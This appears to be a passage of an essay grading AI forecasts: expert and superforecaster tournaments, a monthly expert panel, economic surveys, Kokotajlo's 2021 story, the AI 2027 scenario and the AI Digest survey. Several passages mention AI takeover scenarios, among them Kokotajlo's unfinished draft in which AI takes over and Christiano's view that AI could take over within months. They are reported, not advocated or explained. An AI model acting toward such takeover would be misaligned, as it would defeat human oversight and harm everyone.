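Combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between the groups, since taking the median forecast improved accuracy by more than five times the largest gap between groups. But even the median did not beat extending the past trend, so in 2022 one person using that method could have forecast about as accurately as the 169 people did over four months.

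### Did the experts know more about AI?

The AI experts may have done better because they understood the technology, or simply because they were more optimistic about their own field than outsiders were, as climate experts seem to have been about theirs. If optimism is the explanation, experts' forecasts would look accurate when progress in their field speeds up but too optimistic when it stalls.

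The long-range forecasts give some support to this second explanation. The median date for advanced AI was 2046 among both AI experts and the experts as a whole. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for expecting it early, AI experts should have given earlier dates than experts on nuclear weapons or disease. AI experts and the experts as a whole also gave nearly the same chance, 46% and 45.5%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 20.5%.

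The AI experts did differ from the other groups on 2030, however, giving a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, compared with 3% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters. If that happens, the AI experts' forecast will have been the most accurate of the three, although they too thought it unlikely.

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI, so one more or one fewer optimistic expert could have moved their median date by years. The experts in other fields had also spent weeks in teams with other experts, so they may have adopted their views on AI from teammates who worked on it.

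A better test would use the forecasts people made outside their own field. If AI experts also expected cheap hydrogen, they were probably optimistic about technology in general. If they were more cautious than the climate experts about hydrogen but more hopeful about AI, they either knew more about AI or were attached to it. Separating those last two explanations would require a technology whose progress its own experts overestimated less than outsiders did. On the two climate questions, the climate experts overestimated progress more than outsiders did.

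I suspect knowledge explains some of the AI experts' advantage. They followed new results closely, and results were coming fast in 2022. But their advantage on four related questions is weak evidence that experts will beat generalists on the next technology.

### Who counted as an expert

Two analysts sorted applicants into experts and others by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. These standards are reasonable, but they applied only to people who had applied to take part. The organizers had sought some of these applicants on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. The notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to answer initial questions about their views on existential risk.

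About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts also belonged to something like an enthusiast community. They may have expected AI to arrive early because of their work, because of their friends, or because they had chosen both for the same reason.

Dropouts may have made the sample even less typical. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is an unusual choice for a busy academic, though less so for a superforecaster, who makes forecasts for fun.

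Worry about AI does not seem to explain everything, though. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Being afraid of what would happen by 2100 also gave them no obvious reason to be right about the MATH benchmark.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The tournament's scores are therefore little help in choosing between the forecasts of 2046 and 2060.

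### A panel that answers every month

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. It asks the panel new questions every month and plans to continue through 2028. At the start, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Of the computer scientists, 41 were professors, mostly at leading universities. This is a much broader group of experts than the handful who forecast in 2022 when advanced AI would arrive.

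In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Different groups of experts barely disagreed with one another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical than people at AI companies, despite economists' reputation for skepticism. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions where the institute compared the two groups.

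Some of these forecasts already look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly over the 15 years. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. The experts had disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

A second forecast concerns the longest software task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluator METR. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted what the longest task would be at the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters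 and 3 for the public. Less than three weeks later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The public's median was therefore already too low in May, and a further gain of 13% would have been enough to pass the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The median expert predicted that the figure would reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Reaching eight hours from just over three takes less than one and a half doublings, so progress would have to slow drastically for the public's date to be right.

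### The argument over the scenario question

In the panel's most quoted early result, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress came closest to describing the world. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The figure has been quoted as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which panelists were not asked to estimate.

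A share of votes is different from a probability. A panelist who is certain the "moderate" scenario will win, but expects 23% of colleagues to vote for "rapid", would answer 23%. So would a panelist who sees a 23% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

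Critics also objected that the lowest option, "slow" progress, already assumed very capable AI. Panelists who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway. A defender of the survey replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that most of the slow scenario looked close to what AI could already do in 2025. The average expert expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow", which suggests that few found it wildly ambitious. But the options may have influenced the answers, and nobody can tell from the answers alone by how much.

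The mistake affected how readers understood the answers, but it did not affect the comparison between groups, since everyone answered the same question.

### The dates of June 2026

In results published in June 2026, the panel gave its first dates for AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they expected that agreement if it happened.

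| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave a median chance of 80%. Combining these medians gives an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of about half of 80%, or 40%. Their 75% point, under the same assumption, is 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60% by then. On a straight line between the two dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

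The groups are only three years apart, whereas in 2022 experts expected advanced AI 14 years before superforecasters did. The definitions differ, but the 2026 milestone seems harder to reach than the 2022 one, so superforecasters have almost certainly become much more optimistic. Both groups also raised their ratings of how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Among panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating on a ten-level scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

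On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster change than experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expects AI to beat superforecasters' own benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters see a 70% chance that an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts.

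Perhaps the two groups converged because superforecasters learned from their mistakes. They earned their title largely by changing their minds in response to evidence, and they had more to correct because they had been more wrong about AI than the experts. Some of the convergence could also come from changes in who answered. The 2026 superforecasters may be mostly different people from those of 2022, and the 2026 experts include many economists and policy researchers.

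### What five groups expect of the economy

The widest comparison between groups covers AI's effect on the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey that took eight hours on average, respondents gave the odds of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, then made economic forecasts both overall and for each scenario.

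| | Economists | AI industry and policy | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress in AI itself than economists did. On average, they gave the slow scenario a 45% chance and the rapid one 12.6%, while economists gave them 38.6% and 14%. These differences are much smaller than the disagreements within each group. Among the AI specialists, for example, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ran from about 17% to 60%, so you can infer very little about which scenario someone expects from the fact that they work in AI.

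The groups differed more about the effects of rapid progress. Assuming the same AI, the AI specialists expected economic growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s and the economists expected 3.5%. It is unclear which group should count as the experts on this question. Economists know more about why earlier inventions took decades to raise growth, and they often cited electricity and the personal computer. AI specialists may have a better idea of what such a system could do. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different views of AI's economic effects, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

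None of these forecasts has been tested, because the earliest are about 2030. The researchers got usable answers from 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted (2.5%), while 38 of the 54 superforecasters they contacted (70%) completed the survey. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people they had invited, which made little difference to the results. But reweighting can't correct for the missing opinions of the other 97.5% of experts, and an expert with no strong views about AI had little reason to spend eight hours on the survey.

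## Forecasts made in AI-focused online communities since 2021

Members of LessWrong and similar forums, unlike most superforecasters, had been arguing about AI for years. Since 2021, some of them have made forecasts about the near future that are detailed enough for others to grade.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which appeared on LessWrong fifteen months before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo had trained in philosophy and was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

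Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, and asked what 2023 would then look like, repeating this for each year up to 2026. He gave no probabilities for individual events and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. This was sensible, because a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%, so it is fairer to count how many came true.

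The table compares ten of the story's claims with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the story with Kokotajlo.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
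| Revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by December | Right |
| Self-driving cars are not coming soon | 2023 | Driverless taxis carried paying passengers in San Francisco | Too cautious |
| America and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | American controls began in late 2022 | Over a year too late |
| New factories start to ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
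| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero roughly did so in 2022 | Three years too late |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | "Reasoning" models worked this way | Right |
| AI assistants finally do useful work | 2026 | They do | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | More than a billion do | Too low |
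| The internet splits into political territories with their own software | 2026 | It has not | Wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. Once a model could predict text, companies would train it to chat. Next they would let it write notes to itself before answering, and then have several copies divide up a task and check one another's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble today's teams of AI agents. He thought he was lucky to get the exact years right.

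Kokotajlo was less accurate about how companies would build the agents. He expected companies to use games for training, and imagined assistants that would play video games with users as friends. Companies mostly trained models on programming, mathematics and web research instead. He said he should have roughly calculated the business case, because processing live video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

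Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take, such as building chip factories. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. That prediction was too cautious, so it is a poor defence of his judgment about physical technology, though it suggests that his errors there did not all go in one direction.

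The largest miss was about propaganda. In the story, AI shapes much of the political content on American social media by 2024, and by 2026 most people stay within one of a few heavily censored parts of the internet. Kokotajlo conceded that he was probably wrong. He also said that nobody outside the companies and bot farms has good data, so the part about hidden influence is hard to grade.

Another LessWrong member, Jonny Spicer, graded the story more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025). Spicer found 35 checkable claims for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. (The post's totals for the last two groups contain an addition error.) The share marked fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims did better than those about society, and that the story had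 been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

Spicer spent only about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition. One of the claims that most impressed Spicer was that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, which Collier counted as at least partly wrong. Spicer also asked a language model to grade the claims for 2022 and 2023. The model had no web access, and its marks differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap is another reason to be careful with automatic grades like those Andrej Karpathy collected for Hacker News, though Karpathy's model was newer and could search the web.

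The story also ends before its most extreme event. Kokotajlo later said that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that his median date for transformative AI had been about 2029. Many readers who expected transformative AI to take more than 20 years had told him the story seemed about right, apparently without noticing where it was heading. Its good score up to 2026 therefore supports his account of the early steps, but the takeover remains untested.

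### *AI 2027* and its first year

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, a company automates its programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. There are two endings, one grim and one more hopeful.

The scenario used 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next five years 10%, and all later years 30% in total has 2027 as the most likely year, but does not reach 50% until the end of 2030. The distinction was easy to miss. *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptical LessWrong post, looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but someone from the scenario's side replied that "we actually all agree" that the wait would be longer.

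In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June, taking six months instead of two. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

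The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress. This choice was reasonable and produced a less flattering score, whereas the methods Kurzweil and Hines used to grade themselves made their scores more flattering.

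Because of an error, the scenario's published graph of the length of programming task that AI could complete did not match its underlying model. Progress in 2025 was at 104% of the pace in the model but 66% of the pace on the graph, so readers who relied on the graph could fairly call the forecast a miss.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up, including that AI agents would be unreliable but increasingly independent. Some were very easy because they described how companies were already training AI when the scenario came out. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months or less.

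The scenario placed the start of its rapid acceleration about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65 to correct for the slower pace gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. This correction assumes a constant pace, but the pace changed. A note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July 2026 raised the 65% figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it between 70% and 90%.

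*AI 2027* also gives dates for technologies the Extropians had hoped for. Clark (2025), in *The A.I. Futures Project*, listed them for an online group with Extropian roots. In the scenario, AI cures ageing and uploads a human brain in late 2028, and Drexler's self-copying nanorobots exist by the end of 2035. De Grey gives only even odds of reaching longevity escape velocity by the late 2030s. The scenario's dates all depend on superintelligence arriving first, so any delay in superintelligence would delay them too.

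### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Lifland and Kokotajlo kept revising their forecasts after publishing the scenario, and they report that their expected dates moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the coverage contained substantial errors.

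The dates then moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

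A much larger change came in November, after METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, AI's help with research had been among the measures lagging behind the scenario. An earlier METR experiment had found that early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down.

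Every forecaster in the November update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

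Good forecasters revise their forecasts in both directions as evidence comes in, and these forecasters did so in public. But the size of the November surprise counts against their model. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. If METR's estimate is right, the squared error of that forecast was at least 0.92, and the people with perhaps the boldest well-known forecasts about AI had been too cautious about the next three months.

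### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from a much larger group than Kokotajlo and his handful of co-authors. Its survey got 421 responses, mostly from people who followed the site's newsletter or X account.

According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less, so the group was a mixture of enthusiasts and junior professionals. Half of respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, whereas the thousands of AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. Three-quarters of Epoch AI's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

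| Question | Value before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
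| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The largest error was on the hacking benchmark, where some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, and others had thought the test would be hard.

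The revenue forecast was the most striking error, because people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated its sales by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, still far below the result. The respondents' forecast of public concern was about three times too high, perhaps because people who worry about AI overestimate how much others do.

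Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, which is no better than forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much, but the respondents clearly did better on benchmarks with a history of scores.

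Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy in forecasting next year's scores therefore does not show whose date for human-level AI is better. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, have disagreed by many years about when AGI will arrive, partly because Erdil puts less weight on benchmarks as evidence of how close it is.

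A survey for 2026 opened in January. According to the AI Futures Project, it covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its questions run to the end of the year, so the forecasts have no final score yet.

### Two yardsticks for 2026

METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete half the time, provide a check on these forecasts that is independent of the forecasters. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt had considered it a serious possibility that the horizon would reach eight hours by then, but it had not.

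Progress has since sped up. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Even so, *AI 2027* looks too fast on this measure. A typical version of its model had AI completing tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. It also required an 80% success rate, which is harder to meet than METR's 50%. Getting from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or about eight months at the current rate. So the scenario is at least eight months ahead of actual progress on time horizons, but five months behind it on AI's contribution to research. The gap on time horizons may be smaller than this because METR's newer tasks are harder than the old ones and the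 companies have unreleased models.

Progress in mathematics is a less technical measure, and by this measure Kokotajlo's 2021 story, one of the most admired forecasts from an enthusiast forum, was far too cautious. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Nothing in Kokotajlo's story comes close to this. Its AIs of 2025 produce mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage" when researchers ask them for new ideas about AI safety, and those of 2026 are capable assistants that people chat with.

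### Members who expect a longer wait

Many people on the same forums think the latest forecasts go too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes largely endorsing METR's findings about Anthropic at first, then becoming less comfortable with them. The findings concern only AI research, where a computer can run an experiment and measure the result. An AI that is superhuman at this work might still lack the data to become superhuman at other jobs. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because the company had more computing power for experiments.

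Some economists had argued that better AI researchers would hardly speed up progress, because they would have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a doubling of the pace already rules out the strong version of this view, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. If Tadepalli is right about the extra computing power, however, the doubling is weaker evidence against the economists.

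Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among the best-known sceptics of early dates for advanced AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even this sceptical forecast is not very distant, and he had previously argued for a wait of several decades.

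These disagreements will become easier to score within about two years. If such AI arrives before 2028, a forecast of 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, will have a squared error of 0.12, and Erdil's forecast of 20% will have one of 0.64. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the errors will be 0.42 and 0.04. The two forecasts define the event somewhat differently, and the first has a deadline at the end of 2027 while the second runs to the end of 2028, so an arrival during 2028 would count against both.

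In an earlier test, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would come true. Here, a researcher from the forums was much more sceptical than a leading AI company.

Few of the sceptics' long-range dates can be scored yet, but some of the community's cautious forecasts have already failed. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's 2022 bet against very early human-level AI went badly, and one influential estimate of how fast AI software would improve was far too low. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's view that Ajeya Cotra had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at the first rate and about 240-fold at the second.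 Despite this error, Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

### Failed dates and lucky survivors

In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" on AI. He cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Legg's forecast looks good now, but in the early 2000s Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That central guess was at least 16 years too early. Legg and the institute both took superintelligence seriously when few others did, so judging the group by Legg's forecast alone would overrate it.

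Recent forecasts have failed in the same direction. Kokotajlo acknowledged that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and some others at Anthropic and OpenAI had expected AGI by now, but he thought far more people had dismissed it for years. Another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 in a widely read 2024 essay. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that AI models anyone can download would fade away.

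Kokotajlo's 2021 story may also owe some of its fame to survivorship. He wrote it for a workshop and encouraged others to write their own. If 20 people write such stories and each has a 10% chance of looking impressive five years later, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. People will then discuss that one and forget the rest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, by then Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote "He got it all right" before listing some exceptions, while Spicer's figure was 54%.

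Kokotajlo asked critics to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021 before citing his mistakes as evidence of poor judgment. This is fair, because it would show whether anyone else had done better. But a proper test would grade every scenario from the workshop, including the forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have done this.

*AI 2027* is less open to this objection. Kokotajlo was already known for his 2021 story, and thousands of people read *AI 2027* before they could know how 2025 would turn out. Its first-year record was mixed but respectable, so the success of the 2021 story probably was not pure luck. The AI Digest survey is even less open to the objection, because it scored every respondent on the same questions.

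*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several well-known people moving their forecast dates earlier within two weeks, after METR's report in November. Paul Christiano, who had put the chance of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal below 8%, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These people read one another and were largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Most of them will be wrong if METR has overestimated the acceleration.

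Researchers have barely studied larger, less specialized forums. Members of r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people interested in rapid technological change, post their predicted dates for AGI and superintelligence in a thread each year. These threads would be unusually good evidence because they repeat the same questions and include people who never became famous. No one appears to have published a systematic grading of them, although it would cost very little at the six cents per discussion that Karpathy paid.
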